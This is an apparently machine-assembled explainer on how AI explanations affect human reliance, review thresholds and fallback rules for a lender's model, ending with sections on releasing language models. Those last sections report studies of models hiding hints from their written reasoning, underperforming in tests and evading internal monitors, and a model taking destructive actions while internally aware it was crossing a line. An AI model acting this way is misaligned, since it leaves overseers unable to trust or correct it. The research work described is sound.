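effort of checking < chance that the model is wrong × gain from catching the error

If the model is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right answer, checking a maze earns an average of 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The rule also suggests that people will check less as models improve, because checking a model that is wrong 1% of the time earns an average of half a cent even at the higher bonus. A loan officer paid per completed file has to do the checking but loses nothing if the borrower defaults, so the lender may have to change how it rewards officers before any explanation helps.

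These experiments were unusually favorable to explanations because every wrong route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route was bound to find the error. SHAP and LIME explanations contain no such sign that a prediction is wrong. Still, the experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, and that the same people may behave differently when checking becomes easier or more rewarding.

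### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. Doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures with 199 online workers. Some people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Some waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

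Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time. The table covers only this first step, choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
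| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. It didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. Whether catching more errors is worth losing some good advice again depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

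People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so choosing a design by user satisfaction might let more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both halves of the sample find the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% for those high in need for cognition, and from 9% to 26% for those low in it). Only the high group became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. That group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low group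 rated both about equally.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the lender could choose the cheapest to run. Asking officers for their own decision first also creates the record needed to measure relative AI reliance and self-reliance.

### Explanations that cite the question

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced, motivated players in a quiz tournament. The players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents built on language models. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. This let the researchers see whether the advice changed the team's answer.

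One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the second answered nitrogen with 87%. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but the explanation made the error easy to find. The first agent had used the right method but miscalculated the midpoint. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.

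Teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Following one of their two agents at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching away from wrong answers. In one case, one agent agreed with the players at 95% confidence and the other disagreed at 80%. The players correctly switched because they trusted the second agent's citation more.

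This fits the verification account, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question. But Gor and colleagues did not assign good and bad explanations at random, and agents may cite clues more often on questions they understand. Players also responded to superficial signs. Quotations and similar wording helped predict which explanations they chose, whereas coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question better predicted a correct answer. Citing evidence was the only feature among the top six predictors of both. If agents learned to add irrelevant quotations, players might well follow those agents.

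Answering first didn't protect teams from confirmation bias. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. A loan officer who commits to a decision could similarly treat any explanation that supports it as proof.

### Confidence scores, warnings and practice

A confidence score can help people decide whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement, even though it doesn't let them verify the answer. Suppose a loan officer is right about 80% of files of a certain kind. The officer should generally follow the model when it is 90% confident and their own judgement when it is 60% confident. This works only if the scores match the model's actual accuracy and officers know how accurate they are themselves. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations rarely improve on such scores unless they let people verify the answer,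 which matches the results for beer reviews and law-school questions.

Poorly calibrated scores are much less useful. When the quiz teams and their agents disagreed, choosing the more confident agent's answer was little better than chance, partly because 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score to the explanation when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. A lender that replaces its model therefore has to recalibrate the scores, or officers will read the new model's scores the way they learned to read the old one's. Well-calibrated scores also make it easier to set thresholds for human review.

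Lenders could also warn people about a model's weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their plan beforehand) with 418 members of the British public. Each person looked at 15 skin-lesion predictions, shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

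This group trusted individual predictions slightly more than people who had received the least information (about 73 versus 67 on a 100-point scale). But besides the warning, this group had also seen two example predictions. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and that difference was not significant. Showing confident or unconfident examples made no difference either.

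The experiment measured only ratings. Participants never made a diagnosis that the AI could change, so the experiment can't show whether a warning makes people reject wrong advice. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also so closely related that they may have treated all three as one question. The ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which predictions were right.

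Practice seems to work better when people learn the answers. When agents disagreed, teams in the quiz tournament picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% by the end. Some of this improvement may reflect different question themes, or stronger teams surviving to the play-offs. Fok and Weld describe the same skill in experienced photographers, who know that automatic exposure often fails in snow, so they override it there and trust it elsewhere. They don't need to see how the camera calculated each exposure.

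A lender could train officers the same way, using a mix of old applications that the model got right and wrong. Officers who saw only errors would learn to distrust all of the model's predictions. Neither the tournament nor the skin-lesion study directly compared such training with explanations, so the lender would have to make that comparison itself.

### Radiologists and an unexplained tool

Professionals can sometimes check an AI tool's results even when the tool gives no reasons for them. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe ten months of fieldwork with 40 radiologists in a large American hospital, beginning in January 2019. The radiologists worked in three departments that used AI tools, none of which explained its results, to help diagnose lung cancer and breast cancer and to assess children's bone age.

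In the lung department, radiologists examined each CT scan and made their own judgement before opening the AI results. The tool then drew circles around possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Its results usually differed from the radiologist's first view, which initially made the radiologist less certain. Radiologists then zoomed in on the circled area, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist, faced with three circles he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised that two circles marked parts of bones that can look like nodules.

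All this took time from people who were already overworked, but one of them called it "worth the extra time". In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study of a hospital radiology department, Lebovitz (2019) likewise found that staff often weighed the extra time against a possibly more accurate diagnosis.

In the breast and bone-age departments, radiologists regularly ignored the AI results or accepted them without much thought. The tools in all three departments performed similarly and were equally opaque, and the radiologists had similar attitudes to AI. Lebovitz and colleagues stress that radiologists investigated the results differently, and note that CT scans, mammograms and X-rays allow different depths of analysis. This fits the verification account, because a circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, even though it gives no reason, and the scan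 offers many ways to examine that spot.

An empty result is harder to check because it gives radiologists nothing definite to examine, unlike a circle on a scan or a path that crosses a wall in a maze. When neither they nor the tool found a nodule, radiologists felt relieved and moved on, although both could have missed the same one. The fieldwork recorded how radiologists used the results, not whether their diagnoses improved, so it can't show that the extra effort helped patients.

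*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors can improve their practice by comparing a model's reasons with their own. That benefit could build up over many cases even if no single explanation verified a diagnosis. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports a proposal by Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar to separate the work of AI systems and radiologists more clearly, which would reduce the need for such comparisons.

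### What an approver can verify

Fok and Weld limit their account to individual decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits. Part of their account also applies to people deciding whether to approve a model. Nobody can check every prediction a credit model will make, and no visualization can prove that the model is safe to launch, but a claim that it fails on certain cases is much easier to check.

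Suppose the builder reports that the lender's model underestimates the risk of self-employed applicants. The builder may have taken months to discover this, but an analyst can check it by back-testing the model on that group, which means running it on their old records and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 20 defaults among 500 borrowers and 45 defaulted, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The approver can therefore verify the builder's claim about the group, but the loan officer can't verify the predicted probability for a single borrower, because checking a probability requires outcomes from many borrowers.

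As with the blood cultures in Sepsis Watch, an explanation can suggest which groups to test. It doesn't have to be faithful, since comparison with real outcomes shows whether there is a problem, but an unfaithful explanation wastes the analyst's time and may draw attention away from a worse problem.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) designed an exercise of this kind in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. Participants played an entrepreneur assessing systems that read handwritten numbers. For two equally accurate systems, some participants saw a map of the images on which each system was uncertain, with examples. One system was uncertain about badly written numbers, and the other about clear ones. A layperson can see which pattern makes more sense without understanding how either system works. With loan applications, the lender would need repayment records or an experienced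 underwriter to judge which cases are hard. Participants in the exercise rated trustworthiness and competence, and those ratings may differ from what people would do when deciding on a real launch.

A list of failures has the same weakness as the radiologists' circles, because an empty list may mean only that nobody looked hard. The approver should ask how the builder searched and have someone else search too. If reviewers check n random cases against known correct answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, and it could be far higher in a small group that the sample barely included.

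Approvers also have limited time and their own incentives. They are more likely to properly check a few failures that an analyst can reproduce, each with an estimate of how often it occurs, than a long appendix of charts. Committee members could write down their decisions before hearing the builder's recommendation, as participants did in the meal experiment. They could also write down what result would change their minds, to guard against the confirmation bias seen in the quiz teams.

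## How can explanations inform fallback rules?

An approver who knows where a model fails can sometimes launch it if something else handles those cases. A fallback policy is a set of rules for when to replace the model with a person, a simpler system or no system at all. Explanations can suggest which cases the rules should cover and can help staff deal with them. They don't show how often the model is wrong, so the threshold for each rule has to be based on error rates or well-calibrated confidence scores.

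| Fallback | Example at the lender | What an explanation can contribute | What must come from error rates or confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The model gives no score if income is missing | Showing that a score rests mostly on a filled-in value | Whether such scores are wrong more often |
| Sending the case to a person | An underwriter reviews borderline applications | Pointing the reviewer to facts worth checking | How likely the model is to be wrong, and how many errors reviewers catch |
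| Reverting to a simpler model | The old scoring formula takes over | Showing whether both models depend on the faulty input | Both models' results on the same recent cases |
| Restricting the population served | The model scores only salaried applicants | Suggesting which groups to test | The error rate in each group |
| Switching the system off | Staff assess every application themselves | Helping engineers find the fault | A limit on errors or losses, set before launch |

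Abstaining is the fallback that a local explanation could most directly trigger. If a lender's software replaces missing values with averages, as Kaur and colleagues did with some ages in their census exercise, a feature attribution can show that a filled-in value contributed more to a score than anything the applicant supplied. The lender could withhold such scores, but it should first check on old applications whether they are less accurate.

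Abstaining can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A model that is wrong on 80 of 1,000 applications has an error rate of 8%. If it withholds its 200 least confident scores, and 50 of those are wrong, the error rate on the remaining 800 falls to 3.75%. The 200 applicants without scores still need a decision, so a product manager should report how many cases the model leaves out and whether they come mainly from one group.

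Sending a case to a person does not guarantee a better explanation either. The head of machine learning whom Hong and colleagues interviewed said that her team at least knows which inputs a model uses, while people may not know what influenced them, which could include the colour of an applicant's skin. The lender therefore has to measure its underwriters' errors as well as the model's.

A simpler model is a useful fallback only if it avoids the original fault. If the old formula and the new model get income figures from the same faulty source, they will fail together. Finding such a fault can be slow. A data engineer at a bank told Hong and colleagues that just getting the results of a check on historical data could take several days. Requiring a diagnosis before reverting to the old model would leave the faulty one running in the meantime. It is safer to revert as soon as errors pass a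 set limit, and use explanations afterwards to decide when the new model can return.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an error costs the lender $200 and a review costs $10. Reviewing a case pays when

chance that the model is wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch × $200 > $10

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Review pays when the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| All | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
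| Half | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| A quarter | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

The chance of an error varies from case to case and has to be estimated from calibrated confidence scores. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the reviewers and on what they are shown. If they defer to persuasive explanations, as people did in several of the experiments on over-reliance, they might catch a quarter of the errors instead of half. The threshold for review would then double from 10% to 20%.

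This can make a sensible policy wasteful. Of 1,000 applications, 700 might have a 2% chance of an error, 200 an 8% chance and 100 a 15% chance. Without any review, the lender can expect 45 errors, which cost $9,000.

| Share of errors caught | Cases worth reviewing | Expected cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | The 300 with an 8% or 15% chance of an error | $5,800 |
| Half | The 100 with a 15% chance | $8,500 |
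| A quarter | None | $9,000 |

If the lender assumes that reviewers catch every error, it will send them 300 cases. If they catch only a quarter of the errors, the total cost is $10,450, which is more than the lender would have lost without reviewers.

The better response is usually to improve the review. For example, the lender could hide the explanation until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers then caught half of the errors again and each review cost $2 more, the threshold would be 12%, and the 100 riskiest cases would again be worth reviewing.

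Reviewers also reverse some correct outputs. If they catch half of the errors but reverse 2% of correct outputs, and each of those reversals also costs $200, the threshold rises from 10% to about 13.5%. Even careful reviewers can't catch every error, because some borrowers default after losing a job that looked secure when they applied.

Severe failures need their own threshold for review. If an error would cost $20,000 and reviewers catch half of them, a $10 review is worth it whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.1%. A confidence score that is accurate on average may be badly wrong at that level, and checking a 0.1% error rate takes thousands of cases with known outcomes. For the most serious errors, it may be simpler to review every case of a certain kind, such as all loans above a set size, whatever the model's confidence.

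### Does human oversight need explanations?

In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems. *AI Explainability*, the panel article as republished by Data Privacy Brasil, a panellist's organisation, reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Many argued that people who can't see why a system reached its conclusion end up approving whatever it produces, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that oversight then becomes "a rubber stamp".

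Some panellists were more doubtful about explanations. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become so complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thinks oversight doesn't remove the need for explanations, but she accepted that they are sometimes impossible. In those cases, she said, organisations have to rely on strong oversight and expertise in the field. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted organisations to specify what needs explaining, to whom and why.

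Hardoon's point is the most useful for a fallback policy because the majority's argument is stronger for some people than for others. An engineer who has to repair a model needs to know how it works, but a reviewer who checks one case at a time may not. Lebovitz and colleagues observed lung radiologists who closely examined the results of a tool that came without explanations, because they could look at the scan themselves.

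An explanation can even encourage the rubber-stamping that the panel wanted to prevent. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made the evaluators more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, but didn't improve their decisions.

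Reviewers may stop checking for other reasons too. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* notes that people become less critical as a system seems more reliable, and that careful review uses up the time the system was meant to save. Neither problem comes from a lack of information about the model, so more explanation is unlikely to solve either.

The panel article also recommends comparing how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. This is easy to do, but the result can be ambiguous. Suppose the model is wrong in 12% of the cases under review, and reviewers catch half of these errors and never reverse a correct output. They will reject 6% of outputs. If that figure later falls to 3%, the reviewers may be catching only a quarter of the errors, or the model may be wrong only half as often. The lender would want to act only in the first case,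 and it can find out which has happened by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' files.

### Labels that say when not to use a model

Restricting a model to certain patients or customers works only if the people using it know about the restriction. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe a model that predicted at admission which patients would die in hospital. The team planned to use it to start earlier conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. During a planning discussion, somebody asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

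The model had done well on past records, on data from other hospitals and on live patients, so its performance figures gave no reason to refuse. But the team remembered the asthma rule, which an explanation had revealed in another team's pneumonia model. That alerted them that some patients might have a low predicted risk because similar patients had received intensive care in the past, and that the new use could deny them that care.

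Soon afterwards the team designed the one-page "Model Facts" label that Duke used for Sepsis Watch. It gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, the way the model calculates the score, test results, directions for use, and warnings. Besides the warning about intensive care, the example label, which is for a sepsis model, tells clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis or in settings where nobody has evaluated it, and not to assign treatment automatically from the score.

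Most of the label reports test results on where and for whom the model has worked, and only a small part explains how it works. A hospital that adopts the model therefore needs a new label with results from its own patients. Sendak and colleagues also want a committee to approve both the model and its label, much as hospital committees oversee the use of medicines.

They offered the design as a starting point that needed rigorous testing, and didn't show that it changed how clinicians used a model. According to the American College of Radiology's *AI Transparency*, the label's makers now attach one to every AI tool they build. Some physicians wanted more detail than would fit on a page, so the team wrote an instruction manual for its mortality models.

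American regulation briefly required something similar. From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, such as its intended population, known risks and test results. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025) adds fields to the label to meet this requirement, including who paid for the model and who tested it externally. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the required information to a nutrition label.

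The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule intended to reduce the burden on software developers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC gave among its reasons that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the main readers of the information were the hospital staff who buy and approve software.

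A sheet that clinicians don't open can't stop them from misusing a model, but an approval committee can use it to decide which departments should have the model. Hospitals can demand the information in their contracts, although a small hospital may have little power to insist. Building the most important restrictions into the software is safer. If a sepsis model isn't suitable for intensive care, the hospital can stop its scores from appearing there, so staff don't have to remember the warning.

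### Watching what drives the predictions

A model that was suitable at launch may become unsuitable when its data change. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new federal rule also removes certification audits of how developers monitor such drift. Hospitals may therefore have to do more of the monitoring themselves.

A fallback rule can use feature attributions. In an invented example, a lender's software calculates the attributions for every prediction each month and averages the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score. The lender compares these averages with those from a period when the model worked well. In June, a supplier changes its file format, and the software starts to read many missing records as zero late payments.

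| Feature | Average contribution in January | Average contribution in June | Share of total in January | Share of total in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.12 | 0.03 | 40% | 15% |
| Income | 0.08 | 0.08 | 27% | 40% |
| Loan size | 0.06 | 0.06 | 20% | 30% |
| Age of account | 0.04 | 0.03 | 13% | 15% |

The fall in the contribution of late payments is an early warning, since the resulting defaults might not appear for a year or more. The lender needs to look at contributions as well as shares. Income's share rises from 27% to 40% although its contribution is unchanged, so an analyst who saw only the shares might investigate the wrong feature.

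If nobody retrains the model or changes the explanation method, its average attributions can change only because the applications have changed. The lender could monitor the inputs directly, but it would then get alarms about features that barely affect the score. Monitoring attributions avoids these alarms, and one organisation interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues had wanted to do this.

The method misses changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and payment records as earlier ones may default twice as often. The attributions would look normal while the model underestimated almost every applicant's risk. The lender would see this only in outcomes, such as the number of borrowers who miss their first payment.

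Averages can also hide a fault that affects few people. If late payments stopped contributing to the score at a branch with 2% of the applications, their average contribution across all branches would fall only from 0.12 to about 0.118. The lender should therefore monitor large branches and important customer groups separately. It will also get false alarms, for example when an advertising campaign attracts younger applicants whom the model scores well.

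An alarm is therefore a good reason to send the affected applications to a person while an engineer checks the data. It isn't enough to justify retiring the model. That decision should depend on whether the model's errors have increased. The lender can set the alarm level based on normal month-to-month variation. If it uses a method based on random sampling, such as LIME, it should also fix the random seed so that chance differences between runs don't set off the alarm.

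### Ruling out a failure in advance

Builders can sometimes make a harmful pattern impossible instead of watching for it. A monotonicity constraint guarantees that raising one input, with all the others unchanged, never moves the score in the wrong direction. For a law-school admissions model f, with grade average g and all other inputs x:

if g₂ > g₁, then f(g₂, x) ≥ f(g₁, x)

The head of machine learning whom Hong and colleagues interviewed gave this guarantee for grades and for scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance test. Her team had realised that many of its users' expectations about a model took this form.

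This kind of constraint simplifies the fallback policy. If a school uses the constrained model, its reviewers don't need to check for applicants who lost points because of good grades, so they can spend their time on other errors.

The constraint applies only "with all the others unchanged", so builders have to check any inputs calculated from the constrained one. Suppose the admissions model adds one point for each percentile of an applicant's grades and subtracts two for each percentile by which the grades exceed the LSAT score. The score never falls when grades rise and the gap stays fixed. But if an applicant's grades rise by 10 percentiles and the LSAT score stays the same, the gap also grows by 10. The applicant gains 10 points and loses 20, so the score falls by 10.

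They also have to know the right direction. In the credit network trained by Davis and colleagues, the predicted risk was highest at middling values of the most important feature. If that pattern is real, forcing the predicted risk to only rise or only fall with that feature would make the model less accurate. For the pneumonia model, a rule that asthma can never lower the predicted risk would have prevented the dangerous pattern, but only if somebody had thought of asthma beforehand.

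A constraint also doesn't establish a model's error rate. For example, a model that gives every applicant the same score satisfies every monotonicity constraint but is useless for choosing between applicants.

### What has prompted restrictions in practice

In one documented case, an explanation led the team behind the hospital mortality model to limit its use, but the explanation came from an older pneumonia model, and the team set those limits before anyone had used its own model for intensive care. Duke later changed its rule on when nurses had to phone physicians about Sepsis Watch alerts, without using any explanation of the model's scores.

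Outcomes and deadlines also prompted the interventions in WISeR, a six-state pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the government sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website that wasn't ready. The report draws on coverage of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit.

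In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the approval rate to 84%. If the reviewers changed only requests that the AI hadn't approved, they reversed 22 of every 38, or about 58%, which is far from rubber-stamping. The AI's error rate may be different, because reviewers may have seen extra documents or been more lenient, but a gap this large is a good reason not to let the AI deny requests by itself. The suppliers also earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which a feature attribution wouldn't show.

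An explanation may matter more when stopping is expensive and somebody has to defend the decision to stop. A researcher in manufacturing told Hong and colleagues about a model that detects unusual behaviour in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and the operator's manager will ask why it happened. If the model identifies the factor behind the alarm, the operator can explain the stop and may be able to prevent the same failure from happening again.

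An operator who can't give a reason for stopping might ignore a correct alarm. Suppose stopping a pump costs $10,000 and a breakdown costs $200,000. Stopping saves money on average whenever the chance of a breakdown exceeds 5%, but at a 10% chance, nine out of ten stops will look unnecessary afterwards. An operator who has to justify each stop will probably stop too rarely. The company can avoid this by agreeing on the threshold in advance, so that the operator only has to show that the predicted chance exceeded it. The explanation can then go to the engineer who inspects the pump.

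## What can explanations contribute to decisions about releasing large language models?

Explanations can reveal problems in a large language model that its answers don't show. But when developers have recently given public reasons for releasing or withholding a model, they have mainly cited its behavior in tests and its capabilities.

Suppose the lender wants a language model to answer customers' questions about loans. A credit model might have 24 features, which staff can rank on one chart, but a language model takes whatever text customers type, and they can ask far more questions than the lender could list in advance. Software can score how much each word of a prompt contributed to one reply. Averaging those scores over many prompts is not very useful, because the same word matters for different reasons in different questions. The American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI,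 so the lender has to design its own review.

A language model can, however, write about its own answers, which gives an approver three possible kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How people obtain it | Who can usually obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Ask the model why it gave an answer | Anyone who uses the model | The reason may be plausible but have nothing to do with the cause |
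| Written reasoning | Read the text the model produces before its answer | The developer; customers may see only a summary | The text may leave out what decided the answer |
| Internal analysis | Examine the numbers inside the model as it works | Whoever holds the model's weights | Researchers may misread what the numbers represent |

Afroogh and colleagues define self-explanations as justifications that language models give for their own outputs. If a customer asks a model why it advised her against a loan, it produces the explanation the same way it produced the advice, by continuing the conversation. A sensible reason fits the conversation whether or not it influenced the advice.

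The lender can test such reasons without seeing inside the model. If the assistant cites an income below £20,000, staff can raise the income in the same question and see whether the advice changes. Suppose it changes in 120 of 200 such trials. The stated reason may still have been genuine in some of the other 80, for example if a second problem was enough to justify the advice by itself. But a customer who acted on the stated reason would still have received the same advice 40% of the time.

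### What explanations do to users

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

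Both exceptions fit the view that explanations help when people can check them, because a reader can open a source or notice that two statements contradict each other. But if a newer model writes more consistent explanations while still making many of the same errors, its users lose contradictions as a useful warning.

Long explanations can also mislead users. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in a model's answers but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Users with this added confidence will probably accept more errors. A product manager can easily shorten the explanations and measure the effect. Koch adds that expressing the model's uncertainty in calibrated numbers can partly reduce over-reliance.

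Users may also misjudge how well they performed. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues that Koch reviews, a language model improved people's scores on law-school reasoning questions by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. A lender that runs a pilot therefore shouldn't rely on staff reports of how much the assistant helped.

The experiment closest to the lender's situation is in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). In it, 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask questions in a chat, such as which features mattered most or what minimum change would reverse the prediction. The answers came from five established methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals.

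The chat gave people a somewhat better understanding of the system and more trust in it, but people over-relied on the AI with both designs. Using language-model agents to run the chat made over-reliance worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The language model in this experiment was describing another model's prediction, so a lender could create the same problem by adding a chat window to its existing credit model, even if every SHAP value in the chat were correct.

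### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the model can also use information that it never mentions.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that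 included it, so an approver shouldn't assume that longer reasoning discloses more.

Following a hint takes almost no work, though, and a model may need to write more down when a task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making the bad behaviour in earlier experiments harder to carry out. The behaviour then showed up in the models' written reasoning. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. On this evidence, written reasoning is a better guide to complicated plans than to small biases.

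That protection weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

OpenAI found a related change in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and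 it sometimes evaded detection by the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

These tests mostly show what the model can do when someone instructs it to hide, which may be very different from what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text and concluded that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only moderately reassuring, because a good hidden code would be hard to find.

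Reduced monitorability also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more, and a fall in the number of outputs that human reviewers reject is ambiguous in the same way. Weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because monitors can examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI could check by planting known cases of misbehaviour from both models among the tasks and comparing how many the monitor flags.

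### What internal analysis adds

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers look for ways to make them understandable.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, learns to describe an activation h in words. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces

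error = distance between h and R(V(h))

If R can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description might read, "The customer is a nurse who seems to be testing the assistant." Rebuilding the activation may require only the part about testing, in which case the nurse could be made up without any penalty in training.

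Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They used the tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test although its text didn't mention one. They also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents investigating this model did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is a demanding test, similar to the tests with planted signals that exposed the limits of heatmaps.

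Internal analysis has also revealed things that written reasoning left out. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was taking forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning showed none.

In its card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware of crossing a line. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the model had no internal sign that an action was forbidden, but if it had that sign and went ahead, the developer probably needs to change how it trains the model. An approver can't learn from either finding how often the action will occur.

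Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work internally. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a shift to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. He reports that translating models' internal activity into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

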